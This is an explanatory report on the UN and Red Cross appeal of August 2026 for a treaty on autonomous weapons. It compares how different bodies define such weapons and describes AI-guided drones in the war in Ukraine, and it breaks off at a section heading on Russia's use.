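# The UN's August 2026 Warning on Autonomous Weapons in Active Conflicts

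## The joint appeal of 25 August 2026

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. On 25 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), issued a joint appeal asking governments to start negotiating a treaty on such weapons. They warned that the world was "dangerously close" to the point where machines target people on their own. Alessandra Vellucci, director of the UN Information Service in Geneva, read out the appeal at a press briefing there, and one official from each organisation then took questions.

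Guterres and Spoljaric made their first appeal on 5 October 2023. Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that they asked states to finish a treaty by 2026. Their second appeal came a day after the New York Times reported that an AI-guided Russian drone had killed three civilians in Ukraine. A journalist at the briefing asked about that strike.

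The United Nations' official summary, *UN Geneva press briefing*, dates the appeal to 25 August. In the transcript from UN Geneva (2026), Vellucci also gives the date as Tuesday the 25th and lifts the embargo immediately. The 24 August date given by some outlets therefore looks like a mistake. One of them is Hürriyet Daily News, in *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, though the page itself is dated the 25th.

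### The laws of war and the Geneva talks

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the laws of war, limits how the parties to a conflict may use force. It protects civilians, as well as fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to continue. UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, an explainer from the UN's information centre for western Europe, names three principles that may be hard to uphold with AI-enabled weapons: distinction, proportionality and precaution. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, so an attack that kills civilians can still be lawful. Precaution requires attackers to take every feasible step to reduce harm to civilians.

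The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva. It promotes and helps develop the laws of war, and its delegates work in armed conflicts around the world. It is not part of the UN, and only states, not the leader of either organisation, can make rules that bind states.

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 states parties. The CCW regulates particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. Protocol IV banned blinding laser weapons at an early stage, and supporters of new rules often cite it as the model. But the CCW's members decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. Their main decision-making meeting, the Review Conference, is normally held every five years, and the seventh was in November 2026.

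The drafting happened in a smaller forum, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where CCW states worked on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the term used in the Geneva talks, which began in 2014. Under its latest mandate, which ran for three years, the group was to draft elements of an instrument without prejudging its form, so it could set out what a treaty might contain but could not negotiate one. The ICRC (2026) gives the dates of the group's final session as 31 August to 4 September 2026, six days after the appeal.

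### The text of the appeal

The full text, which the ICRC published, is short. It mentions no specific country, war or weapon, and it does not use the words "artificial intelligence", although much of the coverage was about AI. This fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, since a weapon can select its own targets with quite simple sensors and software.

Newspapers mostly quoted the warning about "a moral red line", which Guterres and Spoljaric define as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". They say the world is close to crossing this line, but do not assert that it has. The line concerns only weapons aimed at people, so a system that shoots down missiles or attacks tanks, even crewed ones, does not cross it. The first appeal, the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, contains almost the same phrase, "a moral line that we must not cross", so the new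 claim in 2026 is that the world has moved nearer to it. Guterres and Spoljaric cite no incident or figure to support this claim.

The two leaders write next that weapons technology has advanced "at record speed", and that the gap between what it can do and what the rules constrain has widened since 2023. States had agreed no treaty on autonomous weapons in that time, which supports the claim about rules. The claim about technology is plausible, but they give no measure for it. They add that advanced technologies on the battlefield are raising the risk to civilians, a remark broad enough to cover remotely piloted drones and much else. They then turn to autonomous weapons, whose "development and use" they call a further escalation that reduces human control over force. They assume such weapons are already in some use, but don't say how much, by whom or against what.

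The joint appeal also cites, as grounds for urgency, warnings from scientists and engineers who develop these systems, but it names none of them. When a journalist asked about industry, Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal, who heads the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, said that a few years ago some companies had called for guardrails so that they could keep growing within the law. This was as much a request for legal clarity as a warning.

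Guterres and Spoljaric write that, without specific rules, future generations may inherit a world in which responsibility for errors and breaches "becomes harder to establish". They did not make this argument in their first appeal, where they wrote that states and individuals "remain accountable for any violations". The two statements are compatible, because the law can hold somebody responsible in principle even if investigators cannot work out who that is.

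In 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric argued that autonomous weapons could create a perception of reduced risk to soldiers and civilians, and that this "may lower the threshold for engaging in conflicts". In 2026 they dropped both the explanation and the "may", writing only that continuing to design weapons "that make it easier to wage war" will undermine efforts towards peace.

They ask for a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that, unlike guidelines or a declaration, obliges the states that join it. They want it to contain "clear prohibitions and restrictions", so some autonomous weapons would be illegal and others legal within limits. They consider the November Review Conference the best available place to launch negotiations. In June, the ICRC (2026) had already asked states to use the conference to start work on a new CCW protocol.

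The second appeal is much vaguer than the first about what to prohibit. In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric asked for a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict, such as those controlled by machine learning, which they described as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". For other autonomous weapons, they wanted limits on where, when and for how long armies use them, the types of target and the scale of force, along with human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off. They also explained why existing law was not enough. It already applies to these weapons, but without a specific agreement states can differ over how. None of this is in the 2026 text. Perhaps they saw less need for it because the GGE had its own draft by then, and they praise the group's progress towards a shared understanding of human judgement and control.

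The second appeal also dropped the deadline. In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric had asked states to conclude negotiations by 2026, and Guterres repeated the date in a May 2025 video message, the United Nations' *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*. By August 2026 states had not begun negotiating. The second appeal calls for negotiations to start "now" but sets no date for finishing them, so UN Geneva's news item *UN chief, Red Cross renew call for rules on autonomous weapons* overstates the appeal when it describes it as renewing a "deadline-driven push". Guterres put the request to the Review Conference on 16 November, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* reported, and the conference ended five days later without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

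### What the officials told reporters

Régimbal spoke mostly about procedure. She reminded journalists that the GGE was preparing for an instrument, not negotiating one, and that a missed Review Conference would mean a long wait for the next. She said autonomous capabilities were becoming "cheaper, more accessible, and easier to integrate into existing weapon systems". When a reporter asked who was preventing formal negotiations, she replied diplomatically that it was not a matter of who was blocking but of where the process stood. Reuters was more direct, reporting in The Irish Times (2026) that Russia and the United States, among others, have opposed new binding rules on the ground that existing law is sufficient. Under a consensus rule, such opposition can block an agreement.

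Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, said that autonomous weapons already exist and that the ICRC is worried about how they are developing. He described systems controlled by increasingly complex AI, which operators may find harder to understand, and systems that search for more kinds of target over larger areas and longer periods, including where civilians live. The person who launches such a weapon does not know who or what it will strike, or where or when, because that depends on what its sensors detect. Before it strikes, a soldier may surrender or a family may walk into the area.

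He stressed that the ICRC wants to ban only those autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly. It wants restrictions on the rest.

A journalist then asked whether there was evidence of fully autonomous weapons already being used against people. Gisel answered that the ICRC had no confirmed evidence of autonomous weapons being used "to directly target human beings", though he thought development was going that way. He added that armies were clearly already using autonomous weapons on the battlefield, and in broader environments than before, which raises the risk to civilians.

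Another reporter asked whether such weapons had ever killed combatants. "Yes, of course," Gisel said. Many warships have carried autonomous defences against incoming missiles for decades, and autonomous weapons have killed combatants in various theatres. The ICRC does not want to ban the ship defences. Gisel pointed out that nothing civilian on the high seas has the speed and shape of an incoming missile.

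These answers are consistent only if being killed by a weapon is different from being its target. Gisel gave the example of a tank. A weapon that selects a tank may kill the crew and civilians nearby, but its target is an object. He had no confirmed evidence of a weapon selecting and attacking a person.

The same distinction came up when a reporter for a French news agency asked whether the three deaths in Ukraine might be the first documented case of an autonomous weapon killing civilians. Neither official would comment on the strike. Régimbal said that AI is a tool that an autonomous weapon can include, but that it does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. Gisel added that some autonomous weapons contain no AI. He also cautioned against talk of a "first", distinguishing between an autonomous weapon directly targeting a civilian and one killing a civilian. He said the second had already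 happened, as incidental harm from an attack on something else, but he gave no place, date or weapon, so the briefing alone is not enough to verify the statement.

A Spanish journalist asked how common autonomous weapons are, such as how many conflicts they are used in or what share of all weapons they make up. Gisel replied that the ICRC has no such figures. He said that states are not very open about what they use, and that some weapons can operate either by remote control or autonomously, so it may be hard to tell which mode was on even in a known strike. If outsiders often cannot tell whether a weapon was acting autonomously, the lack of a confirmed case, which he had mentioned earlier, is only modest evidence that there has been none.

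### How the press reported it

The three big news agencies gave their readers noticeably different impressions. The Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), correctly noted that the appeal stops short of a blanket ban. It also said the UN and Red Cross had not confirmed the use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield, and referred to protecting civilians "for when that day may come". But Gisel had confirmed to reporters that such weapons were in use. The AP's statement would have been correct if it had been limited to use against people. Fortune (2026) and PBS ran the same line.

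Reuters opened with a warning that weapons able to kill without human involvement "could soon be used in conflicts". Further down, its report corrected this, saying that some armies already have fully autonomous weapons, such as anti-missile systems on ships, but that nobody is known to have used them against people. The AFP account by Larson (2026), *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, followed the briefing most closely, quoting Gisel on present use and reporting separately that there was no confirmed case of direct targeting of people.

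Other outlets took a more alarmed tone. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) opened by saying that the "growing use" of autonomous and AI-guided weapons had prompted the appeal. It also attributed to Guterres and Spoljaric the two specific bans that Gisel had set out. Common Dreams wrote of an "intensifying global arms race", whereas the appeal refers to a race "towards greater autonomy". The claim of growing use has some basis, because Gisel spoke of broader environments, but it is a judgement about a trend from an organisation that says it has no numbers. Guterres and Spoljaric did not write that autonomous weapons are hunting people in today's wars.

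### The UN's warnings in June and July

On 15 June, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that drone warfare was creating "a new circle of hell" in several conflicts. He said the UN had warned for years against lethal autonomous weapons and that "this reality is now upon us" (United Nations, *OHCHR / TÜRK GLOBAL UPDATE*, 2026). He asked states to update their laws to require human control and ensure accountability.

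Taken literally, this goes further than the August appeal, because it means the weapons have already arrived. But Türk had just been talking about drones in general, and a drone with a remote pilot who picks each target is not an autonomous weapon. *UN calls for drone regulation in conflict zones*, a report by Ford (2026) for the German broadcaster DW, treated the two as the same. It referred to "autonomous weapons systems such as drones" and gave Türk's figure of more than 1,000 civilians killed by drone strikes in Sudan that year. That figure does not show how many of the drones, if any, chose their own targets.

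Guterres spoke on 6 July at the opening of a UN meeting in Geneva on the governance of civilian AI. In the speech, published by the United Nations as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he said that the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield. His main concern was LAWS, which he preferred to call "killer robots", meaning machines that select a target and take a life without human control and judgement. He called this morally repugnant, said that international law must ban it, and urged states not to "wait for atrocity to act". A UN News story about the speech, carried by Global Issues as *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), opened by describing a battlefield where killer robots "are already the norm", which Guterres had not said.

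On 7 September, two weeks after the joint appeal, Türk told the Human Rights Council that he was "horrified" by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians, and he joined the calls for an urgent prohibition of weapons that take lives without human involvement (Global Issues' *AI*, 2026). The officials in Geneva had declined to discuss the strike.

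## What counts as an autonomous weapon

International forums have no common definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress. Most definitions describe a weapon that picks and hits targets itself after a person switches it on. They differ on what it means for a person to be absent and on which older weapons to exclude.

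### The ICRC's definition

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that, after activation, can "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". To engage a target means to apply force to it, the plainer wording the ICRC used in an earlier position paper (2022). The definition does not require the force to be lethal or the target to be a person.

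The important word is "select". A weapon selects a target when its sensors detect something, such as heat, movement, weight or a radio signal, that matches a "target profile", and the match triggers the strike. A target profile is a general description, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user chooses the description but not the particular vehicle that the weapon strikes.

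"Without further human intervention" covers only the time between activation and strike, when a person may still be watching. The ICRC counts a weapon as autonomous even if its operator can call off an attack, because it fires unless somebody stops it.

This is a broad category that includes mines, the automatic guns that protect warships, active protection systems that shoot down rockets fired at tanks, and sensor-fused munitions, which scan for vehicles beneath them as they fall. The ICRC excludes weapons that are autonomous only in some other function, such as navigation or "locking on" to a target that a person has already defined.

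### The Geneva text

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the running draft of 18 December, characterises a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology. The system must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

The contested word here is "identify". *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reported that the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put it back into the text for this draft. Some participants had worried that it would narrow the category. The text joins three verbs with "and", so a state could argue that its weapon falls outside the category because a person did the identifying, for instance by loading images of a certain tank before launch.

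The chair's team therefore added that a weapon still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. A few observers at a January consultation thought this was not enough. They have a point about the simplest weapons, because a pressure plate reacts to weight and can hardly be said to identify anything.

One further provision broadens the characterisation to include systems that armies can use only to injure people or damage objects, which makes the word "lethal" almost irrelevant. Another could narrow it, because it leaves states free to change the characterisation later and to exclude "certain types of systems", without naming any. A navy could use that provision to ask for its ship defences to be exempted from a treaty.

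The December wording was provisional, because the group treated nothing as agreed until everything was. In July 2026, paragraph 25 of the group's draft final report contained a characterisation that the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called "workable and principled" and asked states not to narrow. The final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) dates from September, so the December sentence is best read as a late draft rather than the settled text.

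### The Pentagon's definition

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon in terms close to the ICRC's, as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The definition expressly includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override. People in the field often say these weapons have a human "on the loop", while weapons that cannot strike until somebody approves the target have a human "in the loop".

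The Pentagon has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may, by itself, find and track possible targets, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target, provided the operator still decides what to attack.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends largely on how specific a "specific target group" must be. The glossary's example is a particular formation of enemy tanks, and it excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. Choosing a type of target therefore does not count as choosing a target under this definition. The ICRC reaches the same result using the concept of a target profile.

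Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* illustrates the gap between the two with a swarm of drones. A brigade launches the swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a human selected. The directive does not set a time limit on the operator's choice or define how far a group can break up before it stops being a group.

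The directive also has exclusions that have little to do with autonomy. It does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or cyber capabilities.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons either. It requires most of them to pass a review by senior officials before formal development and another before fielding, and it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Defense Department official nevertheless told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such rule, and under its definition an autonomous weapon needs no operator input after activation.

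The definitions may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that.

### China's narrower test

China has proposed something much narrower, although it is strictly a test for which autonomous weapons to ban, and not for which weapons are autonomous. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides them into "unacceptable" weapons, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which each state should regulate in its own way. The unacceptable kind has five characteristics:

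- Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- Autonomy: humans neither intervene nor exercise control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims whatever the conditions, the setting or the target.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

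The proposed ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) found that China kept this cumulative threshold through the 2025 sessions of the GGE, and argued that it permits a wide range of systems, many of which China is developing. According to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality, which might leave room for non-lethal weapons.

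China argues that autonomy at some stages of an attack need not make a weapon indiscriminate, and that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence. These are fair arguments against banning every autonomous weapon, but they do not justify banning only those with all five characteristics. An army could escape the ban by fitting an off switch or freezing the software before launch. Existing law already forbids weapons that soldiers cannot aim at a specific military target. China's ban would therefore mostly cover weapons that are already illegal and that few commanders would want, because commanders could not stop them.

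### Drones, loitering munitions and targeting software

News reports often use "autonomous weapon" for several things that are not autonomous, or not always.

A remotely piloted drone stays outside the category even if an autopilot flies it to the area, because the pilot still chooses the target.

A loitering munition circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into it. The name describes how the weapon flies, and either a person or the weapon may choose the target. Just Security gives examples of both. Operators flew earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 for most of the flight and gave up control only in the final dive. Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars by itself, which arguably makes it autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

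Terminal guidance, the on-board software that steers a drone over the last stretch to its target, does not make the drone autonomous when a person has picked the target. The drone would be autonomous if the software could switch to another target after losing the first, because the weapon would then be able to select a target itself.

Decision-support systems propose targets or attacks to people, who then decide whether to act on them. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that one such system, Lavender, marked people in Gaza as suspected militants for possible attack. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The US military uses another, the Maven Smart System, for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a formal, long-term programme.

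Neither system meets any of the definitions above as long as people make the decisions. Some analysts think excluding such systems will prove to be a mistake. *Defining Autonomy*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes defining an autonomous weapon as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without an operator, whether it is inside a munition or is the software commanding one. The report predicts that targeting software will soon work without an operator.

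The proposal addresses a real gap. If software picks a building and sends a drone to its coordinates with no human approval, a definition applied to the drone alone would miss the case, because the drone did not select the target. The Geneva text may already cover it, because weapons and software that work together can be a "functionally integrated combination" even when they are in different places.

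A harder problem, which the ICRC warns about, is that people under time pressure may rubber-stamp what a decision-support system proposes. An officer who does so has still intervened, so the system stays outside the definition. The definitions depend on whether a human makes the decision, and they are not much use for judging how well the human makes it.

### Autonomy without AI, and AI without autonomy

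Régimbal and Gisel told reporters on 25 August that a weapon can be autonomous without AI, and that using AI does not by itself make it autonomous. Both points follow from the definitions, which depend on whether a person or the weapon selects the target. AI is only one way to build the part that selects targets.

Air defences show that a weapon can be autonomous without AI. According to the ICRC, they generally run on simple software with fixed rules. A rule might be to fire at anything that approaches a ship above a certain speed on a certain course. The software doesn't have to learn for the weapon to select and engage targets by itself. The Pentagon takes the same view. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes an official as saying, when the Pentagon issued its current directive, that "not all autonomous weapon systems will incorporate AI-enabled capabilities".

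A drone may use AI to navigate without satellite signals, or to keep a moving truck in the centre of the picture, while a pilot decides what to attack. The phrase "AI-guided drone" could mean that AI chose the target or only that AI steered the drone, so it doesn't establish whether the drone was an autonomous weapon.

AI still matters to the debate because it lets weapons look for more kinds of targets. A fairly simple receiver can match a radar's signal against a list, but recognising a parked truck in camera footage, from any angle and half hidden by trees, takes machine learning. The ICRC worries that some of these systems are opaque, so users cannot understand or predict what the weapon will do.

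### Four hard cases

The table shows whether each of four weapons falls under the three definitions, and whether China's proposed ban would cover it.

| Weapon | ICRC | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Department of Defense | China's proposed ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic gun against missiles | Yes | Yes, unless states exempt it | Yes, as operator-supervised | No |
| Landmine | Yes | Unclear | Outside the directive | No |
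| Drone following a target its pilot locked on | No | No | No, semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone sent to find any object of a given class | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very unlikely |

A ship's close-in weapon system is an automatic gun that detects incoming missiles and shoots at them. Because a missile may be seconds away, the gun in automatic mode fires without the crew's approval, though the crew can stop it. The ICRC and the Pentagon count a weapon as autonomous even if its operators can stop it. Under China's scheme, that ability is enough to make the weapon acceptable. The Pentagon does, however, exempt such guns from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend a crewed ship or a base by hitting objects, not people.

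The definitions differ most on landmines. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, which is reasonable because whoever steps on a mine sets it off, and the soldier who laid it does not know who that will be or when it will happen. Mines arguably fit the Pentagon's definition too, but its directive excludes them. Whether the Geneva text covers mines depends on what "identify" requires and on what states later exclude.

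On a plain reading, an ordinary anti-personnel mine has four of China's five characteristics. It is lethal, nobody controls it, nobody can deactivate it remotely, and it detonates under soldiers and children alike. It lacks only the ability to learn. China would probably call it "automatic" rather than "autonomous". In the working paper, China asks the GGE to draw that distinction but does not define it.

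The locked-on drone falls outside all the definitions because a human selects its target. A pilot marks a truck on the screen and the software follows it, perhaps after the radio link has failed. People sometimes call such drones autonomous because no one intervenes in the last seconds.

The last drone might be set to attack any tank it finds within a certain area. The drone selects the specific tank, within the target type and area its operator has chosen. The ICRC and the Pentagon both count it as an autonomous weapon, and the December text also covers it because of the Geneva rider on target parameters. China's ban would not cover it if the operator could recall it, or if its software did not keep learning in flight.

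### Whether such weapons are in use

By the ICRC's definition, autonomous weapons have existed for decades. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (August 2026) describes them as "already a reality". According to its longer legal paper, armies typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out. An operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are an exception.

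The answer is also yes under the Pentagon's definition, because it includes supervised ship defences. The answer is less certain for attack weapons. Just Security found no reports that the US military has fielded a fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, but it also found no direct Pentagon denial.

Probably no weapon in service has all five characteristics that China uses to define an autonomous weapon. It is hard to name one that learns beyond its makers' expectations and that nobody can switch off.

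CSIS uses a different but also demanding standard, under which a machine receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. CSIS concludes that, by this standard, "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy". Later in the same report, however, it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. Both statements can be true only if "autonomous" means something different in each. The Harpy, which needs only to find a radar that is switched on, would meet the ICRC's definition but not CSIS's end-to-end standard.

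Even with a fixed definition, a weapon's abilities may not match how soldiers use it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", and the drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. But Just Security reports that Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final decision on each target. Used this way, the drone is not autonomous, though a new setting or a new order might be enough to make it so.

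## Autonomous drones in Russia's war in Ukraine

Drones carry out most of the attacks in the war in Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the country's defence minister, put their share of battlefield strikes at about 95 percent (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Many of the drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, small aircraft that a pilot flies into the target while watching video from an on-board camera.

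Both armies have added AI to their drones, mostly to steer them through the last stretch of an attack on a target that a person has picked. Drones that choose their own targets are much rarer, and the best-documented ones are Russian.

### Why both armies want autonomy

An FPV pilot receives video and sends commands over a radio link, which the enemy can jam by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. The link tends to be weakest at the end of the attack, when the drone is low, far from its pilot and close to the enemy's jammers. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months from late 2024, called standard drones "highly susceptible to electronic-warfare jamming" in an essay quoted in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026). Jamming can also block the satellite signals that drones use to navigate.

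Jamming is much less useful if software can finish the attack after the link fails. A simpler solution is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone. Such drones make up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026) in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*. But the cable adds weight, leaves less capacity for explosives and limits how long the drone can fly, as Bondar (2026) pointed out in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

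The other pressure is a shortage of people. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that drone pilots have become prime targets. New pilots take time to train. Courses at Project Archangel, a Russian volunteer network with training centres in about 20 cities, typically last two to three months. Ukraine's infantry is increasingly outnumbered, so its commanders have a strong reason to use machines where they can.

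Jamming and a shortage of pilots call for different amounts of autonomy. Terminal guidance or a cable can get a drone through jamming, but a pilot still has to find and choose the target. To fly many more drones than it has pilots, an army also has to let software search for targets, and perhaps choose them.

### The stages of an attack

An attack has roughly six stages. A crew launches the drone, which flies to the right area. A person or a program then searches the area, recognises what is there, chooses a target and steers the drone into it.

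Software is most often used to steer the drone after the pilot has marked a target. *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones use machine vision in this way for the final several hundred metres. The software can follow a target without identifying it. The Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone, follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, but its software cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor.

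Software can also navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored images and working out the drone's position from landmarks.

In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, a speaker described how computer vision helps drone operators recognise objects and lock on to them.

The table shows who performs each stage in three kinds of drone.

| Stage | Remotely piloted | With terminal guidance | With independent target choice |
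|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Crew | Crew | Crew |
| Navigation | Pilot | Pilot or software | Software, to an area people have set |
| Search | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Recognition | Pilot | Pilot, sometimes with software's help | Software |
| Choice of target | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Final approach | Pilot | Software | Software |

Only drones in the last column are autonomous weapons under the definitions that the ICRC and the Pentagon use.

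### How software recognises a target, and how it fails

To choose a target by itself, a drone needs a model that can recognise one. Developers collect thousands of pictures of military trucks, for example, and people mark and label the truck in each picture. The model's first predictions are close to random. A training program compares each prediction with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its next predictions will be slightly better. After many rounds, the model has rules for identifying a truck that nobody wrote and that even the developers may find hard to interpret.

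In flight, the model scores how well each object it detects matches a known class, and the developers decide how high the score must be for the drone to treat the object as a target. With a lower threshold, the drone will miss fewer real targets but attack more of the wrong things.

Ukraine's Defence Ministry keeps a training dataset from the war with more than two million hours of drone footage and millions of labelled military objects, according to craigssmith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*. In September 2026, Ukraine agreed to let up to 12 British defence companies train models on five million frames of combat footage, according to Mukhina's *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (2026). The companies must work inside a protected Ukrainian system, and the footage cannot leave it.

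An image-recognition model is reliable only on scenes similar to those it learned from. Smoke hides the edges and shapes it uses to recognise a vehicle. A truck seen from directly above is little more than a rectangle, which may match nothing in a dataset of trucks seen from the side. A good decoy, such as a plywood tank, can fool the model because the model has learned only what a tank looks like. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood in muddy fields, the model may have learned partly to recognise mud, and may do worse in snow or on a city street.

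Developers try to keep drones' recognition models up to date by retraining them. The Russian company Kronshtadt built a system called Mushtra-E that collects new images from a unit's own drones, retrains the models and loads them back onto the aircraft. According to Bondar, the system is meant to keep recognition reliable while battlefield conditions change quickly. Retraining helps only after someone has gathered and checked images of the new conditions, so it doesn't help the first drones that encounter a new kind of decoy.

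More footage also helps little when the important difference isn't visible. For example, an army may use the same model of truck as a local builder. Craigssmith describes the hardest technical problem as telling targets apart, such as a soldier from a medic or a military truck from a civilian one.

A drone can also recognise its target and still fail to hit it. According to The Insider, the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July was heading for a petrol station but failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there.

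### How widely Ukraine uses AI in its drones

In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) reported in August that Ukraine also makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to reach 1,000. None of these figures shows how many of the drones have AI.

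In March 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that about 0.5 percent of the drones Ukraine bought had AI guidance. Kateryna Bondar estimated that the military wanted to raise this to at least half of its 2025 purchases, or about a million drones. Ukraine had published no target, so this was an outsider's estimate of the military's goal, and it does not show that the military reached it.

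The share has clearly grown since then. According to Axe, Ukraine began using AI targeting on FPV drones at large scale in 2025. In spring 2026 the technology spread to "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front. Ukraine makes tens of thousands of these drones a year.

More than 70 types of AI and computer-vision system were helping Ukrainian forces hit targets in August 2026, according to a Defence Ministry count reported in УНН's *Понад 70 систем зі штучним інтелектом допомагають Силам оборони вражати цілі* (2026). ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026) added that more than 200 companies develop or make drones with AI, and that soldiers could order 46 such products on a state marketplace. These numbers show a busy industry, but they don't measure how many drones use each system. The ministry aims to put machine vision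 and AI on every drone at the front, so presumably many drones still lack them.

AI guidance seems to make drones much more effective. Breaking Defense reported that an AI-assisted drone was three or four times as likely to hit its target as a remotely controlled one, a figure that comes from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. If half of an army's drones improved by that much, its fleet would score two to two and a half times as many hits. But the figure dates from early 2025, and the gain should be large where jamming defeats most radio-controlled drones and smaller where the alternative is a drone controlled through a cable.

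Nearly all of this is terminal guidance. In September 2026 the ministry announced the results of trials in which seven companies had to guide drones on to moving ground targets. Six passed and received recommendations for purchase. The ministry tested modules for the final approach, although the headline of Шподарева's (2026) report on the trials, *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі*, says that AI drones "find and destroy targets themselves".

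Some Ukrainian drones may be able to choose their own targets. The Bumblebee, from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). Its software helps it pick out a particular target from a database, lock on and strike. This could mean that the drone chooses the target itself, or that it looks for one its crew has already selected. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) concluded in September that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

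### How widely Russia uses it

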